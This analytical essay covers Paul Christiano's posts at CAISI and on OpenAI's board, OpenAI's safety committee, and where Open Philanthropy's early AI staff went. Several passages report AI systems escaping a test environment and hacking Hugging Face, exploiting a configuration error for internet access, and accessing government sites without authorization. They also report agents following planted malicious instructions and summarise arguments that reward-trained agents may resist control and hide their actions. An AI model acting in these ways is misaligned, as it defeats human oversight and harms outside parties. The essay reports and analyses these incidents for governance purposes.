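In June 2025, after President Trump had revoked Biden's order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The new name dropped the word "safety", but CAISI continued much of the testing, including work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and studied foreign models more. In September 2025 it reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found that agents built on the most secure one were 12 times as likely as American agents to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

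Christiano stayed on under the new administration and became a senior technical adviser. Officials who rejected Biden's approach to AI evidently still found him useful, which is good evidence that the government didn't have to share his wider views to value his work. It also suggests that the institute survived partly because it had focused on threats that both parties recognize.

### His posts since September 2026

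On September 9, 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board. The Foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops and sells OpenAI's models. He now holds four posts connected with the two organizations and the government:

| Body | Post | What he can do there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Director | Vote on the charity's decisions, including how it uses its control of the company |
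| Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Member | Help to oversee safety and security across all of OpenAI |
| OpenAI Group PBC board | Non-voting observer | Attend but not vote |
| CAISI | Senior technical adviser | Advise, except on OpenAI matters and all model evaluations |

Several news reports got these posts wrong. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as a director of both the charity and the company, and referred to his work at CAISI in the past tense. Financial News reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department, apparently without realizing that the office was CAISI. These mistakes affect how people judge the appointment. A former official who joins a company raises the familiar concern about a "revolving door" between government and industry. Christiano joined OpenAI's board without leaving the government,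 which is a more serious conflict and explains why he needed a recusal.

Christiano's recusal covers all model evaluations. Federal law already bars government employees from working on matters that affect the finances of an organization they help to direct, so he could hardly have kept working on OpenAI. The broad recusal also keeps him from testing OpenAI's competitors, whose sales could suffer from a bad result. But the government loses his work on the tests it hired him in 2024 to design and run.

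Christiano's recusal from future tests leaves two gaps. He may still be able to advise CAISI on standards for the whole industry, which would affect OpenAI as much as its rivals. He also still has what he learned from working on evaluations of other companies' models. The OpenAI Foundation did not announce a matching recusal on its own side, for example from decisions about how OpenAI should respond to CAISI's findings. Nor did it disclose whether he still has a financial stake from his earlier job at OpenAI.

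Financial News listed the appointment among several moves from government to AI companies. Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI plan, had joined OpenAI in July, and Anthropic had recruited Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as a director. Some observers suspected that the companies were hiring to gain influence over regulation. Christiano is an odd choice for that purpose, because he can't work on OpenAI matters in government and has publicly criticized the company. OpenAI may have gained credibility instead. Karnofsky's seat on the board in 2017 had probably reassured people worried about AI safety, and Christiano is much better known among researchers.

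Christiano's ties to METR create a further problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR released the first independent findings on the incident in August. Christiano started the team that became METR, and he now sits on the committee that oversees OpenAI's response. His knowledge of METR's methods should help him use its findings, but OpenAI would be wise to have another director choose its outside auditors.

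### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

OpenAI created the committee in 2024 to make recommendations. Its first members included Altman, so the chief executive would have been overseeing himself. He left that September, when OpenAI gave the committee and the board authority to delay a release over safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, became its chair. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee reviewed the safety assessment of o1 and would receive regular reports on later models, including after their release.

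The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the nonprofit would keep control of the company. KPBS (2025) reported that, under the new arrangement, the committee can control safety procedures and halt model releases. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected it to play a "pretty active role". OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, which would make it harder to weaken the committee quietly.

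Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the two states obtained. The group considers the most important to be a rule that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. This is stricter than Anthropic's general duty to balance its public benefit against stockholders' interests.

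Another concession probably explains the form of Christiano's appointment. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and Bret Taylor still chairs both. Directors who serve on both boards in effect supervise themselves. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the requirement that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, be off the company's board within a year. Christiano became the second about seven weeks before the deadline. His lack of a vote at the company is therefore part of what makes him independent of it.

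Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, staff first test a model for abilities that could cause severe harm. A group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and the committee oversees that decision. If a model reaches the "High" level of danger, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before release. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

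Managers choose which tests to run and how to present the results before a case reaches the committee. Helen Toner had similarly complained that OpenAI's directors depended on what the company told them. Christiano can do more about this than most directors because he has designed such tests and would know what to ask for if one were missing. But he has little help. In November 2025 the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff, and a critic of the restructuring urged OpenAI to hire some.

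*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. If the report is right, the committee has lost some of the people whose work it reviews, and a skilled new member would only partly make up for that.

### How dangerous he thinks the next few years are

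Christiano (2026) explained his decision in a post on the day of the announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that neither the industry in general nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

His argument begins with the automation of AI research, which OpenAI had predicted it might fully achieve within 18 months. Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Once it happens, each improvement in AI also improves the AI that develops the next one. This feedback might be strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He thinks AI could advance more in the six months after full automation than it has since 2017, when researchers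 introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expects the result to be "superintelligent" AI, far more capable than people.

The second part concerns motives. Companies train AI agents by rewarding success, and an agent may learn to pursue whatever tends to produce reward instead of what its developers want. It might then resist human control and conceal what it has done. Researchers had long considered this possible in theory, and Christiano thought the recent incidents showed it was more than theoretical. His worry is partly about a descendant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, his own method, which also trains a model to earn reward that only approximates what people want.

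He put the overall risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and described these estimates as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. If the first year passes safely, they imply a risk of about 11 percent over the following two years, or nearly 6 percent a year.

By November he was more worried. In a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked him to estimate the chance of AI taking over within a year. Christiano said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about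 a month.

The increase from 4 to about 10 percent is inexact because the second figure was a loose answer in conversation. It fits his other estimates, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarized him as giving even odds of disaster if the industry presses ahead as fast as it can. Half of one-third is about 17 percent, which matches "significantly more" than 10. But this shows only that his beliefs are consistent. Neither number can be checked against past cases of superintelligence, and the result depends mostly on the estimate of one-third.

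### The call to stop improving algorithms

In the same interview, Christiano said AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

The proposal is narrower than a halt to all AI development. Companies improve models partly by using more chips and partly by finding methods that get more from the same chips. Methods are easier to steal than data centers, because a few files may be enough. If a rival country stole these methods, American companies could no longer slow down safely, because the rival might keep going. Every improvement they make now would therefore make it harder for them to stop later, when stopping might matter most.

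Recent break-ins support his premise. According to Constantin, Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If amateurs could do that, a foreign intelligence service could presumably do better. He thought fixing the problem would take at least several months, and possibly six to 12.

Christiano's case is weakest on developers outside the two companies, because other American developers and Chinese ones could keep improving their own algorithms during the pause. If they are good at this, the leaders would lose much of the advantage he wants them to save for later by pausing for a year. If they rely mainly on copying the leaders, the pause would slow everyone down. His case is therefore strongest if most of the important methods come from a few companies and spread through leaks.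 It would also be hard to verify that a company had stopped, since researchers can improve an algorithm while fixing a fault or making a model safer.

Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, but he didn't say what anyone's position was. OpenAI has not announced that it will stop improving its algorithms.

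Christiano's committee may not be able to make OpenAI stop. Its clearest power is to halt a release, but the danger he describes could arise before any release, while AI systems inside the company are improving their successors. The committee's control over safety procedures might cover that work, as might the framework's rules for models at the "Critical" level. OpenAI could remove the doubt by giving the committee explicit authority over training and internal use.

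### Looking for evidence of his influence

Eleven days after Christiano joined, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, but it had resumed by late October. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization.

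The timing is poor evidence that Christiano caused the pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that it was the second in three months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, had reported the first on August 18, three weeks before Christiano's appointment. OpenAI had therefore already paused some training in response to a serious incident before he joined. Altman was also publicly calling for the industry to slow down.

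On September 28 OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the committee also had the power to halt. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The company attributed the delay to its researchers' concerns and did not mention the committee. Managers may hold back a model because they expect the committee to reject it, in which case the committee has influence that the public can't see, or because their own staff have persuaded them.

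This is hard to judge because the committee has said so little. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view.

Christiano wants people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the most convincing evidence would be a published decision by the committee to stop a model that management had approved. If no such dispute arises, the committee could publish its reasons for allowing each major release and list the tests it relied on, along with any it requested but did not receive. It could also hire its own staff and let an outside group check OpenAI's security before the company resumes work that Christiano considers unsafe. These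 steps would be easier to attribute to the committee than a pause would be, especially if OpenAI had resisted them before he arrived.

Christiano has already been more open than Karnofsky, who left almost no public record of his views from his four years on OpenAI's board. Within ten weeks of joining, Christiano had publicly urged the company to stop some of its central research, and OpenAI evidently tolerates that much dissent from a director. If it continues the research and his estimate of the risk keeps rising, he will have to decide whether his place on the committee still justifies lending the company his credibility.

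## Where the other early staff and advisers went

Christiano, Amodei, Karnofsky, Toner and Beckstead attract attention because they went on to hold powerful posts, so their careers are a poor guide to what usually became of people who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI program. A fairer sample also includes the analysts who never held leadership positions and the people who stayed.

### Nine staff members and four advisers

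The roster includes everyone whom a dated public record places in the program before 2020, either as a staff member working on AI grants or research or as a technical adviser. It leaves out Cari Tuna, who approved grants in every cause. Nine staff members qualify:

| Staff member | Role | Next known post | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Executive director, later co-chief executive; left in 2024 | Carnegie Endowment, 2024 | Anthropic |
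| Nick Beckstead | Research analyst, then program officer, 2014–2021 | Future Fund, 2021 | Secure AI Project |
| Daniel Dewey | Program officer for AI, by 2016 until 2021 | Independent work on AI safety, 2021 | The same, 2022 |
| Howie Lempel | Program officer, by 2015 | Ran 80,000 Hours and Effective Ventures UK | Open Philanthropy, 2024 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Research analyst from 2015, later head of AI policy grants | Stayed | Coefficient Giving |
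| Helen Toner | Research analyst and grants manager, by 2015 | Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI | CSET |
| Joe Carlsmith | Research analyst, 2018–2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic |
| Kathleen Finlinson | Research analyst, from 2018 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Catherine Olsson | Senior program associate, 2019–2021 | Anthropic | Anthropic |

*New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine 2019) introduced the last three and least familiar people, Carlsmith, Finlinson and Olsson, along with ten colleagues who mostly worked on other things. Carlsmith, who had been a doctoral student in philosophy, was investigating how quickly the most advanced AI systems would improve. Finlinson, a mathematician, was studying how much of AI's past progress had come from better computer hardware. Old hardware prices were much harder to collect than expected. Olsson interviewed applicants for a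 fellowship that funded doctoral research in AI.

Lempel is the only person on the list known to have left and come back. Berger writes in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that Lempel led the organization's first work on global catastrophic risks in 2014, then ran two of its major grantees. He returned at the start of 2024 and soon became interim head of all its work on those risks.

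Of the four advisers, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano works for CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Jacob Steinhardt's latest confirmed employer is Stanford, where MIRI reported he was in 2016, so his entry is badly out of date.

Ajeya Cotra narrowly misses the cutoff. She was on the staff by 2017, when, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, she was studying whether hens are better off on cage-free farms. She later estimated when transformative AI might arrive, but it is unclear how much of that work she did before 2020. The roster also leaves out the seven professors and one graduate student who reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, because Open Philanthropy kept their names private. Contractors and assistants with no public profile may be missing too. They are less likely to hold prominent jobs, so the roster probably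 still makes the group look somewhat more successful than it was.

### How many went to frontier labs

| Latest confirmed post | Staff | Advisers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Think tank | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other nonprofit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Government | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 |
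| All | 9 | 4 | 13 |

A third of the staff ended up at a frontier lab. Including advisers, the figure is five of 13, or 38 percent. It could be higher, because the entries for Dewey, Finlinson and Steinhardt are old or blank. If all three now worked at labs, the total would be eight of 13. Including Cotra, who has moved to METR, would add one person to the nonprofit row.

The staff figure is the better measure of where the program led people, because Amodei and Olah already worked at frontier labs while they were advising. In 2017 a reader of Open Philanthropy's grant pages pointed out that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favored approaches to safety based on it. Labs hire people with machine learning skills, which Olsson also had. She had been a research engineer at OpenAI and Google Brain before she became a grantmaker, so her move to Anthropic was a return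 to an earlier career.

First moves were much more varied. Of the seven staff members known to have left, only Carlsmith and apparently Olsson went straight to a lab. The others chose a think tank, a university center, another funder, a nonprofit and independent work. Karnofsky's first move was to a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in April 2024. He said he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end confusion about his role in funding decisions, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company.

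Working at Carnegie made Karnofsky somewhat more independent of Open Philanthropy, but he remained closely tied to Anthropic. While there, he wrote about the principles behind voluntary safety commitments, including Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, according to the Harvard profile *Holden Karnofsky*. Nine months later he joined Anthropic to help design that policy. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that the company had not announced his hiring.

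All five people at frontier labs are at Anthropic. Personal ties explain part of this, since the company's founders included two of the program's advisers and Karnofsky's wife. But Anthropic also presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so people who worried about AI would have been drawn to it without knowing anyone there. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. It would help to compare them with AI safety researchers who had never worked for Open Philanthropy. If those researchers joined Anthropic at a similar rate, personal ties would matter less.

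### Dewey, Olsson and Muehlhauser

Dewey became an Open Philanthropy grantee almost immediately after he left. In April 2021, he was still the investigator for that year's class of four doctoral fellows, whose funding came to about $1 million in total, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The next month, the organization recommended $175,000 to support his work. He planned to summarize existing research and investigate possible projects to help junior researchers see how they might contribute. According to Open Philanthropy, a second $175,000 grant in 2022 supported a website explaining the global risk from AI and proposals for safety experiments.

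Open Philanthropy disclosed Dewey's old job when it published the first grant, and named Beckstead as the investigator. Beckstead had been Dewey's manager, so he knew better than any outsider what Dewey could do, but he was poorly placed to compare him with strangers who wanted the same money. A colleague who had never worked with Dewey could have made the final judgment with little effort, since the sum was small and the proposal easy to understand.

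Olsson's later career is less well documented. *Catherine Olsson*, her entry in LLMpeople, an online directory of AI researchers, describes her work at Anthropic on safety, building helpful and harmless assistants, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The directory is a weak source for details, though it cites her website and her Anthropic author page.

Muehlhauser, by contrast, has stayed for more than a decade. According to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, he was an analyst who investigated subjects including forecasting and animal consciousness before he led the grants on AI governance. He also sat on Anthropic's board alongside this job until 2024. Because he stayed, the policy side of the program kept a leader who remembered why it had made its early grants, including the one to CSET.

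That began to change in July 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would take over American AI policy, while Muehlhauser's team concentrated on AI governance and international policy. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on science, immigration and AI. He was not part of the early AI program, so he may question some of its assumptions. But he is hardly an outsider, since Open Philanthropy was an early funder of his think tank and Muehlhauser helped recruit him.

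### How the technical team disappeared

Technical grants had no leader as permanent as Muehlhauser was for policy grants. According to Open Philanthropy's review of 2016, Dewey was the only person working on AI full time that year, with help from Beckstead, Toner and Karnofsky. Olsson joined in January 2019. By about 2020 Beckstead was running the technical team and managing Olsson and Dewey. All three left in 2021.

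Nobody took charge of the whole program after that. Karnofsky handled the larger grants, such as those to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Asya Bergal, who had spent only half her time on the technical team, handled the smaller ones. She had joined in April 2021 after working as an AI researcher and a trader at a cryptocurrency hedge fund, according to Romero (2021), in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research (2021)*.

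Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered researchers up to $1 million each over as much as two years. Beckstead started the project and, with Bergal, wrote the explanation of the risks it was meant to address. The handover was awkward because he left for the Future Fund about two months before proposals were due on January 10, 2022. That left the applications to Bergal, who had been at Open Philanthropy for nine months.

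Established programs continued after the change. Open Philanthropy reported that its doctoral fellowship grew to 11 people in April 2022, with about $1.84 million in support over five years. A fellowship with a known purpose and a working application process can run without the people who built it. It takes more experience to find an unknown researcher, or to decide that a well-known group no longer deserves money, than to run such a program.

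Karnofsky and Bergal then moved on to other work. Cotra began making grants around November 2022, as the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on technical research. FTX collapsed that month, and she was soon spending all her time on emergency grants to researchers who had lost their funding. She didn't return to a more normal program until late January 2023. Beckstead's move therefore hurt the technical program twice, first when it lost its manager and again when his new fund's failure took up his successor's first months.

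Open Philanthropy had enough money and was able to hire. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, reported 27 new full-time staff since the previous update and a plan to hire more than 30 people in 2022. But technical grantmakers are unusually hard to replace, because people who can judge alignment research can often do it themselves or work at a lab. The team also had no leader, so nobody was clearly responsible for recruiting. Cotra made one hire through a private search early in 2023, and Open Philanthropy did not advertise widely for her team until that September, nearly two years after Beckstead left.

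The shortage also made conflicts of interest harder to handle. While Cotra led the technical grants, she was on Redwood's board, as Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra* shows. She could recuse herself from decisions about Redwood or her husband's research group, but in early 2023 there was no other specialist to make them.

Carlsmith left for Anthropic in 2025 to help design Claude's character. Cotra has since joined METR to study how people might lose control of advanced AI. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* records that she led Open Philanthropy's technical program in 2024, then worked on the strategy for its AI giving in 2025.

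### Spending rose as the team shrank

Losing the whole team might be expected to reduce the grants. The available totals suggest that it did not:

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $11 million | All AI grants |
| 2017 | About $40 million | All AI grants, including $30 million to OpenAI |
| 2022 | About $25 million | Technical AI safety only |
| 2023 | About $25 million by early October | Technical AI safety only |
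| 2024 | $40 million | Technical AI safety only |
| 2025 | More than $130 million expected | Technical AI safety only |

The early figures include policy and the later ones do not, so they are not directly comparable. Without the OpenAI grant, the 2017 total was about $10 million, slightly less than in 2016. Of that, $6.5 million went to three technical grants to MIRI, a group of AI researchers at Berkeley, and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford. Technical grants in 2022 came to nearly four times as much. Cotra, who supplied the estimates for 2022 and 2023, also said both were considerably larger than the annual amounts in the several years before, even though fewer people were doing the work.

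A small staff can spend more by making bigger grants, since a $10 million grant to a familiar group doesn't take ten times as long to investigate as a $1 million grant. Karnofsky's part in the larger grants fits this explanation. Losing the team therefore probably hurt mainly the people whom staff would have had to seek out, such as researchers with an unusual idea and no friends at Open Philanthropy, and spending totals don't show the grants they missed.

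Cotra thought the program could "pretty readily double or more" with enough staff. She wrote this while advertising jobs on her team, so she had a reason to stress how much new people could achieve, but later spending supports her claim. Open Philanthropy reported in a 2025 job notice that its technical grants reached $40 million in 2024 and that it expected to give more than three times as much in 2025. More staff can't explain all of this growth, because AI had also become much more capable, many more people wanted to work on its safety, and Open Philanthropy was spending more across all its causes.

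If Cotra was right that a full team could have doubled the giving, the staff shortage kept about $25 million from technical safety research in 2022 alone, close to what Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI over three years. The estimate is rough because it assumes that enough good projects existed a year before she made the claim. Still, failing to replace three grantmakers promptly may have been Open Philanthropy's most expensive mistake in this period, though it drew far less criticism than any of its famous grants.

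## How shared backgrounds affected oversight across these posts

Some of Open Philanthropy's early AI staff and advisers moved into posts where they could vote to dismiss a chief executive, while others could only publish test results or advise officials.

| Post | Appointed by | Duty owed to | Main ties | Disclosed | Recusal | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, OpenAI board, 2017–2021 | OpenAI, alongside a grant | OpenAI's charitable mission | Wife and brother-in-law worked there | Family ties were public | Unknown | Raised safety concerns; no known vote |
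| Toner, CSET, from 2019 | Georgetown University | The university | Former employer was the main funder | Funding | Case by case | Research and advice to officials |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, from 2021 | Himself and his co-founders | Stockholders and the public benefit | Sister is Anthropic's president; Moskovitz invested early | Share filing, 2026 | No tie-breaking vote if conflicted | Runs the company |
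| Toner, OpenAI board, 2021–2023 | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's charitable mission | Former boss married to Anthropic's president | Her career, but not who proposed her | None known | Voted to dismiss Altman |
| Beckstead, Future Fund, 2021–2022 | FTX Foundation | The foundation | Adviser or trustee of large grantees | Little | None published for grants | Awarded $160 million |
| Christiano, ARC's tests, 2022–2023 | Himself, as founder | ARC's charitable purpose | Formerly at OpenAI; friend of Amodei | Limits of the tests | None known | Published findings |
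| Cotra, technical grants, 2022–2024 | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Husband led a research group; on a grantee's board | Board seat | Unknown | Recommended grants |
| First trustees, Anthropic, from 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic's public mission | Jobs or funding linked to Open Philanthropy | Names; trust agreement only in 2026 | Two resigned over conflicts | Elected directors from 2024 |
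| Christiano, US government, from 2024 | Commerce Secretary | The public | Formerly at OpenAI; Anthropic trustee | His OpenAI job | Left Anthropic's trust; no evaluations since 2026 | Tested models with companies' consent |
| Christiano, OpenAI Foundation, from 2026 | The Foundation | The Foundation's mission | Former OpenAI employee; still advises CAISI | Government job and recusal | At CAISI only | Public criticism; no known vote |

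In four of these cases, OpenAI or Anthropic chose the people who would oversee the company. Only Christiano, in his government job, was appointed by an official with no stake in the companies he would examine, and he gave up his Anthropic post before starting. Published recusals are rare and recent. Among these people, only Toner used a formal power against a company's management, and OpenAI's new board reversed that decision within days.

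### Whether ties soften scrutiny

A friend may ask fewer questions than a stranger, and an overseer who hopes for a job or continued access has a reason to be gentle. Beckstead's dealings with Sam Bankman-Fried are the clearest example. Despite reported warnings, he seems to have checked Bankman-Fried, a donor from his own movement, less carefully than he had checked grantees. Professional investors with no such ties also missed the fraud, so friendship explains only part of the failure.

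Christiano's first months on OpenAI's board fit least well with the idea that shared backgrounds weaken oversight. He had worked at OpenAI and lived with Anthropic's chief executive, yet he publicly urged both companies to stop some of their most valuable research. The OpenAI Foundation had left open whether he held OpenAI shares. In the discussion under his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he said that he had held none when he joined NIST and holds none now.

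In the same discussion, one reader noted that Christiano had written more mildly than he would have if he were not a director, although another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. Christiano also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He had not said so publicly before, even though after signing it he had tested OpenAI's models for ARC and joined the government's testing program. Such a promise can keep a tester quiet even if he feels no loyalty to the company.

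Toner's ties were to people at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so her critics accused her of being too hard on OpenAI. A shared background can bias an overseer for or against a company, depending on whether her friends work there or at a rival.

The best numbers on whether the prospect of a future job softens scrutiny come from a study of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on financial markets. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) tested two opposing hypotheses about the agency's trial lawyers. The "human capital" hypothesis is that lawyers who want a private job enforce the law more aggressively to show their skill, and the "rent seeking" hypothesis is that they go easy on defendants to please the firms that could hire them.

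The researchers compared the lawyers' later careers with the outcomes of their cases. An early version of the study, described in Treasury & Risk (2012), covered 336 lawyers and civil suits from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive, referring more cases to the Justice Department or naming more chief executives as defendants. This supports the human capital hypothesis, though ambitious lawyers may simply be both tougher in court and more likely to find private jobs.

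Critics pointed out that the data left out a lot. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any case reached court. A study of lawsuits misses any investigation that a lawyer quietly drops. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still considered the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

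The finding about SEC lawyers applies only partly to AI. A defense firm can profit from tough SEC enforcement, because its clients then need more help, and it has good reason to hire a lawyer who beat it. An AI company gains much less from a harsh report about itself. An evaluator may also be negotiating a job with the company under review, whereas the SEC's lawyers mostly moved to firms that represented defendants. Labs hire people who find real flaws, so an evaluator can still impress a future employer by being rigorous, but the study gives little reason to ignore job talks between evaluators and the companies they review.

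One such case arose in November 2026, when the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman noticed that an evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR could truthfully answer "No" on an industry checklist because the question covered only whether evaluators worked for the company at the time. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so readers could take them into account. A company with less candid evaluators could have passed the same check without readers learning of such talks.

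### Expertise and connections

Defenders of these appointments say few other people had the necessary knowledge. Their argument is strongest for Christiano's government job, because in 2024 hardly anyone else had designed tests for dangerous abilities in AI models.

The defense is weakest for Anthropic's first trustees. Their main task was to choose good directors, which doesn't require skill in testing models, and only Christiano was an AI researcher. Anthropic later recruited Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine from outside the circle. Even if few experienced leaders in 2023 took the risks of AI as seriously as Anthropic did, that was a poor reason to fill an oversight body from one network.

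*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) offers a way to separate the value of expertise from that of connections. It followed former congressional staff who had become lobbyists and compared their revenue before and after a senator they had worked for left office. The senator's departure doesn't change how well a lobbyist understands the law, so a sudden fall in revenue reflects the value of the connection. Revenue fell by 24 percent immediately and stayed down, and the loss was larger if the senator had been more senior. The remaining revenue, about three-quarters, presumably reflects both expertise and other contacts.

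Similarly, Christiano stayed after the Biden officials who had hired him left in January 2025. An appointee valued only for his connections would probably have left with them. Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House looks more dependent on a connection, because Matheny, CSET's founder, hired him. But Buchanan was also a cybersecurity expert, and we can't tell from one hire how much each factor mattered.

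The lobbying study is useful for thinking about who gets hired and gets meetings, but much less useful for judging policy, because it measures what clients pay and not what senators do. Connections can therefore be valuable to the people who have them even if those connections don't change any laws.

### Shared beliefs about working at the labs

For ten years, members of this group repeatedly concluded that people worried about AI should fund or join the companies building it. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers leaned that way in 2016, and the grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic followed. Five of the 13 early staff and advisers now work at Anthropic. This pattern is the best example of how people who think alike could make the same mistake, although it is still unclear whether funding and joining these companies was a mistake. Moskovitz has complained that he invested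 in safety and not racing, which suggests he thinks part of it went wrong.

Joe Carlsmith, who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, gave the most careful defense of this choice when he moved to Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, argued that frontier labs can do useful things that outsiders can't, or can't do as well, such as studying the most capable models, sharing credible evidence of danger, setting good standards for the industry and supporting regulation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefits probably outweighed its contribution to the race. He also felt worse about the future when he imagined the industry without Anthropic.

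Carlsmith also argued that a person can do good inside a harmful organization, for example by making a dangerous product safer. He therefore did not need to be sure that Anthropic as a whole did good to justify joining. He would help design Claude's character and expected to learn how AI development works in practice, after years of writing about it from a distance.

Carlsmith had serious reservations about Anthropic, his new employer. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He supported global restraints on superintelligence until researchers understand how to build it safely. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would.

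His weakest answer concerns the concentration of talent. He accepted that gathering so many safety-minded people at Anthropic could lead to groupthink and make them less willing to criticize the company. He thought the job suited him well enough to join anyway, and wrote that he was "mostly just biting the bullet". That may be right for one person whose skills suit the job. But if 50 people reason the same way, their individually sensible choices can together leave governments and nonprofits short of staff.

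Carlsmith negotiated the freedom to write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except about his own work there. He was less strict about money. A reader asked why someone evaluating Claude should own shares that might lose value if he found a serious problem. Carlsmith accepted the shares, citing his family, his own security and the good he could do with donations, but said he might give them up later. Another participant suggested that working among people who share a belief could distort judgment even more than owning shares, and selling his shares would not address that risk.

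When Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he liked Carnegie's network partly because it was "well outside my usual network". Nine months later he was at Anthropic, where several former colleagues and his wife also worked.

Altman's dismissal shows that people can make the same mistakes without thinking alike. Sutskever came from outside Toner's circle, yet both voted before hearing Altman's side and failed to prepare the staff. Inexperience and fear that the plan would be discovered are enough to explain those errors.

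### When oversight looks like one faction's work

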